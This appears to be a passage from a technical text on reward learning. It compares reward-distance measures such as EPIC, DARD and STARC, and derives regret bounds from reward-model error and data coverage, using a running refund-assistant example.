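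Because of this omission, EPIC can treat opposite reward functions as nearly identical. For example, suppose the true reward in the room and its negative are both modified by adding a lottery that gives 100 if pressing the switch warms a cold room and −100 if it fails to. The lottery's expected value is zero, so the two functions still rank all policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1. But their EPIC distance, with uniform distributions over states and actions, is about 0.009, because the same large numbers dominate both functions.

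EPIC has a regret bound, but the bound is proportional to the $L_2$ length of the reward function, not to the range of achievable returns. The lottery makes the length enormous while leaving the range at 4/3. On this ground, Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense, and they also show that it is not complete. However, EPIC's bound holds for every transition function, and its small distance, though misleading in the original room, is reasonable for most rooms like it. For example, if the switch worked 60% of the time instead of 50%, the lottery would be worth 20 per attempt and the two functions would agree about nearly everything.

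EPIC also has a practical problem because it draws states independently, which produces transitions that never happen. A reward model may return nonsense for these because it was trained on nothing like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* and proposed DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance, which draws next states from the transition function instead. According to Skalse and colleagues, that paper does not prove a regret bound for DARD. They also show that impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, three states form a cycle and every action from a given state leads to the same next state, so all policies are equivalent. Yet two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance.

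### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures, including regret itself, on randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95. They drew pairs of random reward functions and moved from one to the other in 16 steps, because two independent random functions are nearly always far apart. This produced 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they found the best policy under each function, calculated its normalised regret under the other, and averaged the two regrets. The correlations below all use the $L_2$ norm.

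| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.304 |
| Plain distance after normalisation | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL without the step that removes redistribution | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |

Removing scale produced the largest gain, followed by removing shaping and then redistribution. Switching to the $L_1$ norm, which adds up absolute differences, raised the STARC figure to 0.873. A measure outside the STARC family did best, at 0.876. It removed only shaping, but weighted each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have much of the same effect as removing redistribution.

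The environments may have given STARC an advantage, because the random rewards varied freely with the next state, which creates many differences that only redistribution can explain. That advantage could be smaller where the reward depends mainly on the state and action. Also, none of the reward functions were learned from human feedback.

In a second test, Skalse and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated control task with continuous states and actions, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the task's reward with four others, using the full $L_2$ distance instead of half of it, so the maximum was 2. The estimates had the right order: 0.90 for a shaped version of the task's reward, 1.26 for a version with an added second target, 1.38 for a random function and 1.71 for the negative of the task's reward. But the shaped version is equivalent to the original, so its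 true distance is 0.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. Noise also seems to have lowered the estimated distance for the negative of the reward function, since the true distance is exactly 2. Unrelated functions typically lie about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart, and independent noise in both estimates would push every estimated distance towards that figure. Such estimates can still help a developer choose between reward models, but they are no use in a regret bound because they would make an equivalent model appear dangerous.

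### What feedback can never reveal

More than one reward function usually fits the feedback, even when the feedback is unlimited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest asking whether these functions differ in a way that matters for the intended use. For instance, if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same best policy, a designer who only wants that policy can pick any of them.

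Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their returns. Shaping changes the return of a complete trajectory by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so comparisons between complete trajectories with the same starting state cannot reveal it. Comparisons can reveal it if the trajectories are cut off early in different states, because a term for the final state then remains. Designers can infer the reward's scale only if they already know how noisy the judges are, since doubling every reward has the same effect as making the judges more consistent. Not knowing the shaping or the scale is harmless, because neither affects the ranking of policies.

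The noise in the labels is helpful, because perfectly consistent judges would show only that asking is better than refusing and refusing is better than paying unchecked, not by how much. A policy that asks 60% of the time and pays unchecked 40% of the time has a true return of 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 from always refusing. If refusing were worth 0.9, that policy would be worse than always refusing, but perfectly consistent judges would still make the same choices between single responses.

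Demonstrations, where the system watches someone perform the task, work in a similar way. In the common Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's long-run value minus the value of acting optimally and $\beta$ sets how consistent the demonstrator is. Skalse proves that such a demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which are both harmless. In the refund case with $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator would ask 51% of the time, refuse 31% and pay unchecked 19%, and the ratios between these frequencies determine the reward differences.

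A flawless demonstrator reveals less, because someone who always asks for evidence shows that asking is best but not which of the other two actions is worse. Skalse proves that optimal demonstrations cannot in general determine the ranking of policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions. They do determine the set of optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. A guarantee based on optimal demonstrations therefore has to assume that the optimiser finds an optimal policy. All these results also assume that the model of the judge or demonstrator is correct.

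A difference between the learned and true rewards that is harmless in one environment can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a learner watches a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the room and learns the true reward plus an extra term, which is −1,000 when the switch warms a cold room and 1,000 when it fails. At a success rate of 50%, the extra term averages zero and doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, so no demonstration can rule it out. If the success rate rises to 51%, the term lowers the expected reward of each attempt by 20, and the best policy under the learned reward leaves a cold room cold. Comparisons between trajectories would have exposed the extra term, because judges see whether each attempt succeeded.

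A different discount rate causes the same problem. Shaping that has no effect on the demonstrations at $\gamma_1$ is equivalent to an extra reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ at $\gamma_2$, and nothing in the demonstrations limits the size of $\Phi$. Skalse proves that after any change in the transition function, however small, some pairs of reward functions that fit the demonstrations have a STARC distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for a change in the discount rate, as long as actions affect what happens next. In practice, a fitting method that favours small rewards would probably not produce a lottery of 1,000, but that protection would come from the method rather than the data.

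### The missing ingredient

STARC gives designers the right quantity to control but no way to measure it. Computing $d(r^*,\hat r)$ requires the values of both reward functions, and the main obstacle is obtaining those of the true reward, $r^*$. The transition function is less of a problem because VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action. Skalse and colleagues could calculate distances in their experiments because they had written every reward function themselves.

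Comparing reward models with each other can show that at least one is wrong. STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two models are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward. But two models that agree may both be wrong, since models trained on the same labels may share the same mistake. An upper bound on a model's distance from the true reward has to start from something that the labels can estimate, such as the average error under the data distribution.

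## Deriving a regret bound from a reward error

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and the data include every action in every state, a bound on the average reward error gives a bound on regret. The derivation is easiest to follow backwards, starting with the largest error the reward model makes anywhere and then relating it to the average error.

### From the largest error to regret

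Let $e$ be the largest gap between $\hat r(s,a)$ and $r^*(s,a)$ over all states and actions. (If the reward also depends on the next state, take its average over next states first.) A policy's return is the sum of its rewards weighted by the occupancy measure $\eta^\pi$, so the error in its predicted return is

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat r(s,a)-r^*(s,a)\big)$$

The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$, and these weights add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward error at each step is at most $e$, so the predicted return is wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is $10e$. In the one-step case, $\gamma=0$ and the bound is $e$.

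A reward model that overrates every action by exactly $e$ reaches this limit and does no harm. Harm comes from errors that favour one policy over another. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under the reward model. Their true returns differ by

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

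The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher predicted return than $\hat\pi$. Each of the other two is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so the regret before normalisation is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

The factor of two appears because errors on two actions can add together. Suppose the reward model in the refund case scores asking for evidence 0.3 too low and refusing 0.3 too high. Asking then scores 0.7 and refusing 0.8, so the optimiser selects refusal. The regret is 0.5, which is more than either error alone but less than their sum of 0.6.

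Real optimisers don't find the exact maximum. If the policy they find has a predicted return within $\omega$ of the highest, the middle bracket is at most $\omega$, and the bound grows by $\omega$.

### From the average error to the largest

Labels tell designers about the average error under $D$, not the largest. Let $d$ now stand for the smallest probability that $D$ gives to any state and action. The average $\varepsilon$ includes the largest error with a weight of at least $d$, so $\varepsilon \ge d\,e$, and therefore $e \le \varepsilon/d$. Write $G$ for the gap between the best and worst true returns. Substituting for $e$ and dividing by $G$ gives

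$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{d\,(1-\gamma)\,G}$$

To keep normalised regret at or below $B$, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{B\,d\,(1-\gamma)\,G}{2}$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $B$, $d$ and $G$ are. So in any finite problem with full coverage, for every regret limit above zero there is a positive error tolerance that guarantees it. The guarantee covers every reward model within the tolerance. It has the same form as the soundness property that Skalse uses, a constant times a measure of error, but here the measure is an average that labels can help estimate.

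However, the tolerance depends on $D$ through $d$. No single positive $\varepsilon$ works for all data distributions, since $d$ can be arbitrarily small. If $d$ is zero, the argument gives no bound.

The tolerance also depends on $G$, which designers can't observe but can bound using the reward model. Let $\hat G$ be the gap between the best and worst predicted returns. Each differs from the corresponding true return by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so $G$ is at least $\hat G - 2e/(1-\gamma)$. Designers can therefore use $\hat G/(1+B)$ in place of $G$. When $B=0.1$ and $\hat G=G$, this lowers the tolerance by about 9%.

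### How the tolerance shrinks

The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Smallest data share, $d$ | Discount rate, $\gamma$ | Range of returns, $G$ | Regret limit, $B$ | Sufficient $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

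Making the rarest action ten times rarer, or the regret limit ten times stricter, cuts the tolerance by a factor of ten. Lengthening the horizon from one step to ten has the same effect if the range of returns stays at 1. This could happen in a task where only one decision matters but the reward model scores every step, so its errors add up over all ten. If every step matters equally, the range of returns grows with the horizon and the two effects cancel, as in the last row.

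Another problem with longer tasks is that they usually involve more states, which lowers the maximum possible value of $d$. The probabilities in $D$ add up to 1, so $d$ can be at most one divided by the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, $d$ cannot exceed 0.0001, even if the designers spread their data evenly.

The tolerance for reward error is practical in small problems with evenly distributed data. The room with a heater switch has four state-action pairs, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the true returns run from 1/3 to 5/3. If each pair makes up a quarter of the data, an average error of at most 0.008 keeps normalised regret below 0.1. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. Some of them must have a probability of at most about $10^{-94}$, so a tolerance proportional to that probability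 is too small to be useful.

### The refund assistant with a regret limit of 0.1

For the refund assistant, $\gamma$ is 0, $G$ is 1, and $d$, the share of the data in which the assistant pays unchecked, is 0.001. The general formula requires an average error of at most 0.00005 for a regret limit of 0.1.

Half of that strictness comes from the proof. The derivation let both of the compared policies suffer the largest possible error, $\varepsilon/d$, at the same time. But a reward model that spends its whole error budget on one action has nothing left for another. Counting the errors together avoids paying twice. Dropping the middle bracket from the earlier equation leaves

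$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\big(\eta^{\pi^*}(s,a)-\eta^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r^*(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{d\,(1-\gamma)}$$

The second inequality holds because the two occupancies at any one pair differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and each error enters $\varepsilon$ with a weight of at least $d$. In the refund case, if the optimiser wrongly prefers paying unchecked to asking, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least the true gap between them. Their sum is at most $\varepsilon/0.001$, since both actions have a weight of at least 0.001 in the data. An average error of 0.0001 therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.1.

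Someone who knew the true rewards could tolerate a far larger error. For paying unchecked to look as good as asking, the reward model's errors must close a gap of 1. The average error is smallest when the whole error falls on paying unchecked, which adds $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$ to the average. For refusing to look as good as asking, the errors must close a gap of only 0.5, but refusing makes up 9.9% of the data, so this adds at least 0.0495. If the average error is below 0.001, asking therefore still has the highest learned reward, and the regret is exactly zero, well within the limit of 0.1.

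The tenfold difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 comes from not knowing the true rewards. A guarantee that holds without that knowledge has to cover the case in which paying unchecked is worth 0.89 and refusing is worth 0. In that case, an error of slightly more than 0.11 on paying unchecked, or about 0.00011 on average, is enough to cause a regret of 0.11. So 0.0001 is the right answer for a designer who knows only the data shares and the range of rewards. The smaller figure of 0.00005 comes from a looser calculation.

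The figure of 0.001 is of little direct use, because a designer who knew the gaps would already know which action is best and would not need to learn a reward. Partial knowledge of the gaps can still help. If the designer is sure that every inferior action is worse than the best one by at least 0.3, then with this single kind of request, any average error below $0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.0003$ rules out a mistake.

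### Measuring how far a policy moves from the data

The smallest probability in $D$ is a poor summary of the data when there are many prompts. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 equally common kinds of request, each with the same three actions, rewards and data shares as before. The rarest combination of request and action now has a probability of 0.000001, so even the improved formula lowers the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.0000001. But the problem is no harder, because each kind of request is as rare in use as it is in the data, so a mistake about it adds correspondingly less to the regret. The tolerance should instead depend on how much more often the policy takes an action than that action appears in the data.

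For the one-step case, let $D_\pi(x,a)=\rho(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in use, and let $w = D_\pi/D$ be the ratio between use and data. An average under the policy is the same as a weighted average under the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big]=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w\,(\hat r-r^*)\big]$$

Statisticians call this a change of measure. In the example with 1,000 kinds of request, $w$ is at most 1,000, which again gives a tolerance of 0.0001.

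A single action with a huge ratio would still dominate such a bound, even if the policy hardly ever took that action. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, allows for how often the policy takes it:

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}\;=\;\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2$$

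Here $\varepsilon_2$ is the root-mean-square reward error under $D$, and $C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]$ is the coverage coefficient. Weighting by $w$ turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's own actions, so $C(\pi)$ equals the average of $w$ under the policy. Because the average of $w$ under $D$ is always 1, $C(\pi)$ also equals 1 plus the variance of $w$ under $D$, and this variance is known as the chi-squared divergence.

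Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this inequality for language models as their reward-shift lemma. Their objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the penalty is the same for every reward function, so it cancels. The proof requires that the policy never produce anything the data could not contain, and that $C(\pi)$ be finite. Papers scale the coefficient differently. Tang and colleagues use the name for the square root of $C(\pi)$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use $C(\pi)$ as here but define the divergence as half of ours, so the coefficient is 1 plus twice their divergence.

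The table shows the coefficient for five refund policies and the resulting limit on the error in their value when $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.01.

| Policy | $C(\pi)$ | $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ | Limit on value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as the data | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Always ask | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.011 |
| Ask 95%, refuse 4%, pay unchecked 1% | 1.12 | 1.06 | 0.011 |
| Always refuse | 10.1 | 3.18 | 0.032 |
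| Always pay unchecked | 1,000 | 31.6 | 0.316 |

The policy in the third row pays unchecked ten times as often as in the data, but its coefficient is still close to 1 because a large ratio adds to the coefficient only in proportion to how often the policy takes the action.

The same argument covers longer tasks. Multiplying the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a probability distribution over states and actions, which replaces $D_\pi$. The bound on the value error becomes $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon_2/(1-\gamma)$.

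### From value error to regret again

Regret involves two policies, and counting their errors together works here as well. In the one-step case, applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the difference between their ratios gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)}\;\varepsilon_2$$

Huang, Zhan and colleagues derive a bound of this form, up to a constant factor, as a step towards a stronger result. They measure the error in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, both drawn from the reference policy. Comparison data provide information only about such differences.

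Lee and colleagues achieve the same thing by subtracting each prompt's average error, and they show that limiting this centred error is enough to limit regret. Centring never increases the mean squared error and can reduce it greatly. For example, a reward model that overrates every response to angry customers by 0.3 but is otherwise perfect has a centred error of zero. The mean squared error in differences is exactly twice the mean squared centred error.

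The new bound does not help with the refund assistant if the optimiser may return any policy. The coefficients for always asking and always paying unchecked sum to about 1,001, so a regret limit of 0.1 requires $\varepsilon_2$ to be at most 0.0032. An error of 0.1 on paying unchecked and none elsewhere has a root-mean-square of 0.0032 and an average of 0.0001, so the new requirement matches the earlier one in this case.

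The advantage appears when the policy stays near the data. Suppose training returns the policy that asks 95% of the time, refuses 4% and pays unchecked 1%, and its predicted return is 0.03 below that of always asking. Subtracting this shortfall from the regret limit leaves 0.07 for $\sqrt{1.11+1.12}\,\varepsilon_2$, so $\varepsilon_2$ can be up to 0.047, about fifteen times as much.

An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows how unevenly one dataset can cover different policies. It has one prompt and four actions. With 100 comparisons, the reference policy in their construction chooses an action worth 0.5 with probability 50%, a good action worth 1 with probability 0.5%, a bad action worth 0 with probability 0.5%, and another action worth 0 with probability 49%. The learner has two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of the good and bad actions. With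 probability 13%, neither the good nor the bad action appears in any of the 200 sampled responses, and both candidates then fit the data equally well.

If the learner picks the wrong one, its average error is 0.01 and its root-mean-square error is 0.1. The policy that always takes the bad action has a coefficient of 200, so the bound on its value error is 1.41, which is too large to be useful. Its actual error is 1. The policy that always takes the middling action has a coefficient of 2 and a bound of 0.14. The same data and reward model therefore support a reasonable estimate for the second policy but not for the first.

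### Prompts and responses

A policy can leave the data behind because customers ask new things or because the policy answers old requests in new ways. Tang and colleagues separate the two. Let $\rho_D$ be the distribution of prompts in the feedback data and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy that produced the responses there. On the scale used here, their result is

$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_D(x)}\right]}_{\text{prompt part}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{response part}}$$

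Suppose 10% of the shop's labelled requests came from abroad, but after the shop expands, half of its requests do. The prompt part is then $0.5^2/0.9+0.5^2/0.1 = 2.78$. For the policy that asks 95% of the time, the response part is 1.12 in both groups, so $C(\pi)$ is 3.11. The limit on the policy's value error is therefore 1.67 times what it was before the expansion, even though the policy is the same.

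The product is exact when the response part is the same for every prompt, but otherwise it can be far too high. For example, suppose an assistant always asks for evidence, except on 1% of requests, where it always pays without checking. If the mix of requests matches the data, the assistant's true coefficient is about 11, but the product is 1,000 because the response part is the maximum over prompts, however rare the worst one is. The split is therefore better for finding the source of a problem than for calculating the final bound.

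The two sources also need different remedies. The shop can reduce the prompt part to 1 without changing the policy, by matching the mix of requests in its labelled data to the new mix of customers. To reduce the response part, it must either keep the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ or label responses like the ones the policy now gives. If a share $c$ of the labelled responses to each prompt comes from the new policy, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so a share of 10% keeps the response part at 10 or below. But a reward model fitted to the new labels leads to another policy, whose responses those labels may not cover.

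### Which policies the data must cover

Before training, $C(\hat\pi)$ is unknown because nobody knows which policy the optimiser will return. A guarantee made in advance has to use the largest coefficient among all the policies the optimiser might choose, which researchers call all-policy coverage. Maximising a reward model without restriction usually leads to a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt. The coefficient of such a policy is 1 divided by that response's probability in the data. The largest coefficient therefore depends on the rarest response again, and the huge number of possible responses is as much of a problem as before.

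Even moderate changes per token compound in long responses. If each token multiplies the coefficient by 1.05, a 200-token response has a coefficient of about 17,000, and the bound on the value error is 131 times $\varepsilon_2$.

Some optimisers cannot move that far. Best-of-$N$ sampling returns a response only if it appears among the $N$ draws, so it can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of $N$. Its coefficient is therefore at most $N$ when the draws come from the policy that produced the data and the prompts have the same distribution. With an $\varepsilon_2$ of 0.01, the limit on its value error is 0.04 for 16 draws and 0.32 for 1,024. This is consistent with the decline in accuracy at large $N$ on school mathematics problems, but the limit only permits such a decline and doesn't predict it. Too few draws are also a problem, because the method then misses good responses.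 The guarantee by Huang and colleagues against a comparator policy requires $N$ to be at least a constant times the comparator's coefficient times a logarithm that grows as the reward error shrinks.

A developer can also choose from a short list of policies, such as 20 checkpoints saved during training. Only those 20 then need coverage, and regret is measured against the best of them rather than the best policy that exists. Choosing among them introduces a small error because the developer estimates each checkpoint's predicted return from a finite sample. A bound by Tang and colleagues allows for selecting a policy after seeing the evaluation results. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each and no penalty term, it puts every estimate within about 0.04 of the predicted return, with 95% confidence. The selected checkpoint can therefore fall short of the best predicted return on the list by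 about 0.08, which would use up most of a regret limit of 0.1. A million prompts reduce the shortfall to about 0.008. These evaluations use only the reward model's scores, so they require computation but no human labels.

More evaluation does nothing to reduce $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon_2$, which depends on the feedback data and the fit.

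## Why thin data defeat a fixed error tolerance

Suppose the reward model for the refund assistant scores asking for evidence and refusing correctly, but gives paying without checking a score of 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.001, because that action is rare in the data. But the model scores paying without checking as highly as asking for evidence, so a policy that always does it is optimal under the model and has a normalised regret of 1.

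The change-of-measure bound equals the actual error in this example. The policy that always pays has a coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ of 1,000, and the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon_2$ is $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.032. The bound on the value error is therefore $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times\sqrt{0.001}=1$. The actual value error is also 1, because the model predicts a return of 1 and the true return is 0. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality becomes an equality when the reward error is proportional to the ratio of how often the policy takes an action to how often the data contain it. The two are proportional here because both are zero except on paying unchecked. No proof could tighten the bound without extra information about the rewards or the model.

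A smaller error tolerance doesn't help if designers choose it without regard to the data. In the table, the mistake stays the same while paying unchecked becomes rarer.

| Share of data that shows paying unchecked | Average error | $\varepsilon_2$ | $C(\pi)$ for always paying | Possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

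For any tolerance above zero, unchecked payments can be so rare in a dataset that this reward model's error is within the tolerance. So no fixed tolerance can guarantee a regret below 1 for every data distribution.

The mistake is also hard to notice. If 0.1% of responses in the original data pay without checking, the misled model's accuracy in predicting the judge's choice on fresh comparisons from that data would be only about 0.05 percentage points lower than a perfect model's.

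### How ordinary training produces such a model

Maximum likelihood can produce the same kind of error as the invented refund model, even from honest labels. Zhu and colleagues prove this using a problem with one prompt and four actions. Each action has three known features, and its true reward is the sum of its features weighted by −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
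| A | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between A and B, and one is between B and C. A and B differ only in their second feature, so those comparisons give information only about the second weight. Only the comparison between B and C gives information about the first weight.

C is better than B, but a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model prefers B 27% of the time. When the judge prefers B, maximum likelihood usually gives the first weight a positive value. A then scores higher than D, and B scores higher than C, so the policy that maximises the learned reward picks A or B. That policy's true reward is at least 1 below that of D, the best action, and rewards span only 1.1 in total.

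The theorem says that there is a problem with four actions and linear rewards, together with a way of sampling comparisons, such that for every $n>1$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{MLE}})\big]\ge 0.1$$

while a pessimistic method achieves, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}})\le \frac{c\,\log(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $c$ is a universal constant. The pessimistic method scores a policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. The figure of 0.1 comes from multiplying three numbers: a probability of at least 0.26 that the judge prefers B to C, a probability of at least 0.5 that the other comparisons are not too lopsided, and a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues write out the middle step only for $n$ above 500.

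The construction is somewhat artificial because the number of comparisons between B and C stays at one as $n$ grows. If those comparisons made up a fixed 0.1% of the data, a million labels would include about 1,000 of them, and maximum likelihood would almost certainly get the first weight right. The theorem therefore shows that no number of labels is enough for every way of sampling, though learning may still succeed on a particular dataset that keeps growing.

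Huang, Zhan and colleagues ask whether failures like this happen because the data lack the necessary information or because the algorithm uses it badly. In this problem the cause is the algorithm, since the pessimistic method succeeds with the same labels, even though no judge ever sees D. The data still provide the needed information because the reward difference between D and C is the second weight, which is also the difference between A and B, and the data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A and B.

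### The cost of covering every policy

A designer who wants to use an ordinary optimiser could try to collect data that cover every policy. This works well for the refund assistant. If each of the three actions made up a third of the data, no policy's coefficient would exceed 3. An average error of 0.033 would then be small enough to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, whereas the original data require an average error of 0.0001 for the same guarantee.

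The largest coefficient grows with the number of possible responses, $N$. At least one response has a probability of at most $1/N$ in the data, so the policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least $N$. The largest coefficient is exactly $N$ if the data are spread evenly over the responses, and larger otherwise.

For responses of only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $N$ is about $10^{47}$. Even with evenly spread data, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if $\varepsilon_2$ is below about $2\times10^{-25}$. Much of that strictness is unavoidable, because a reward model that is exact except for giving one worthless response the top score could still lead to a regret of 1. Its average error would be about $10^{-47}$ and its $\varepsilon_2$ about $3\times10^{-24}$.

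Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of these sequences, would not solve the problem. If only one sequence in $10^{30}$ made sense, about $10^{17}$ would remain. The optimiser would also have to be unable to produce gibberish, because a reward model can give a high score to nonsense that no judge has seen. Evenly spread data would be a poor use of labels anyway, since judges would spend nearly all their time comparing random strings.

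### Replacing the number of responses with a number of features

The calculation assumes that a reward model's error on one response is unrelated to its errors on the others. If responses share features, labels on some limit the errors on the rest.

Suppose the reward of a ten-token response is the sum of ten amounts, each fixed by a token and its position. The reward model then has 500,000 weights to learn instead of $10^{47}$ separate rewards. If the data are evenly spread, each token makes up 1/50,000 of the data at its position, so the errors on two tokens at the same position can differ by at most $\sqrt{100{,}000}$ times the standard deviation of the errors there. Summing over the ten positions with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{10}$, so the predicted difference in reward between any two responses is wrong by at most $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}\,\varepsilon_2$,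 or $1{,}000\,\varepsilon_2$. When returns range from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon_2$ of 0.0001 keeps regret to at most 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general result for rewards that are weighted sums of $k$ known features. Let $u(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-r^*(x,a)$ be the reward model's error. Under conditions on the size of the weights and features, maximum likelihood gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

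$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u(x_i,a_i)-u(x_i,a_i')\big)^2}\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the two responses in comparison $i$, and $c$ depends on the size of the rewards. The number of possible responses does not appear. If every response has a feature of its own, $k$ equals $N$ for a single prompt and nothing is gained. In that case the comparisons must also link all the responses in a chain. A response that no judge compares with anything else could have any reward.

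This inequality limits errors only on the pairs in the data. Extending it to a new policy requires data that cover the features the policy relies on. The four-action problem had only three features, but just one comparison in the data was informative about the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing as the next comparison the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. In the four-action problem, the next judge would compare B with C, or another pair that differs in the first feature, instead of comparing A with B again.

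The saving depends on a strong form of realizability, meaning that the true reward must be exactly a weighted sum of features the designers already have. The token model clearly fails this condition because it gives the word "pay" the same value after "please" as after "do not". Features from a trained language model are much richer because they depend on the whole text, but they may still leave out information that affects the true reward. If a genuine receipt and a skilful forgery produce the same features, every choice of weights gives them the same reward.

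When even the best weighted sum is slightly wrong, the remaining error can fall on rare responses, and a small error again fails to ensure a small regret. The lower bound by Lee and colleagues shows that more labels do not remove this part of the loss, which grows with the coverage coefficient.

### Comparisons of whole trajectories

In tasks with many steps, the data may need to cover each step separately or complete sequences of steps. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines a coefficient for each kind of coverage. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio between how often a policy takes a given action in a given state at a given step and how often this happens in the data. The trajectory coefficient is the largest such ratio for the probabilities of complete trajectories.

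The trajectory coefficient can be exponentially larger than the per-step coefficient. Zhan and colleagues prove that for every $C\ge1$ and every number of steps $H$, some task has a per-step coefficient of $C$ and a trajectory coefficient of $C^H$. For example, suppose the target policy always makes the same choice at each of 20 steps, and the data contain that choice half the time, independently at each step. The per-step coefficient is 2, but the trajectory coefficient is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

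Per-step coverage is the usual requirement when the learner observes a reward after every step, but it is not enough when judges compare whole trajectories, because each judgement depends only on the trajectories' total rewards. Suppose the refund assistant can ask for a receipt and then, as a separate decision, call the courier. In half of the recorded conversations it only asked for a receipt, and in the other half it only called the courier. Judges preferred each kind of conversation equally often.

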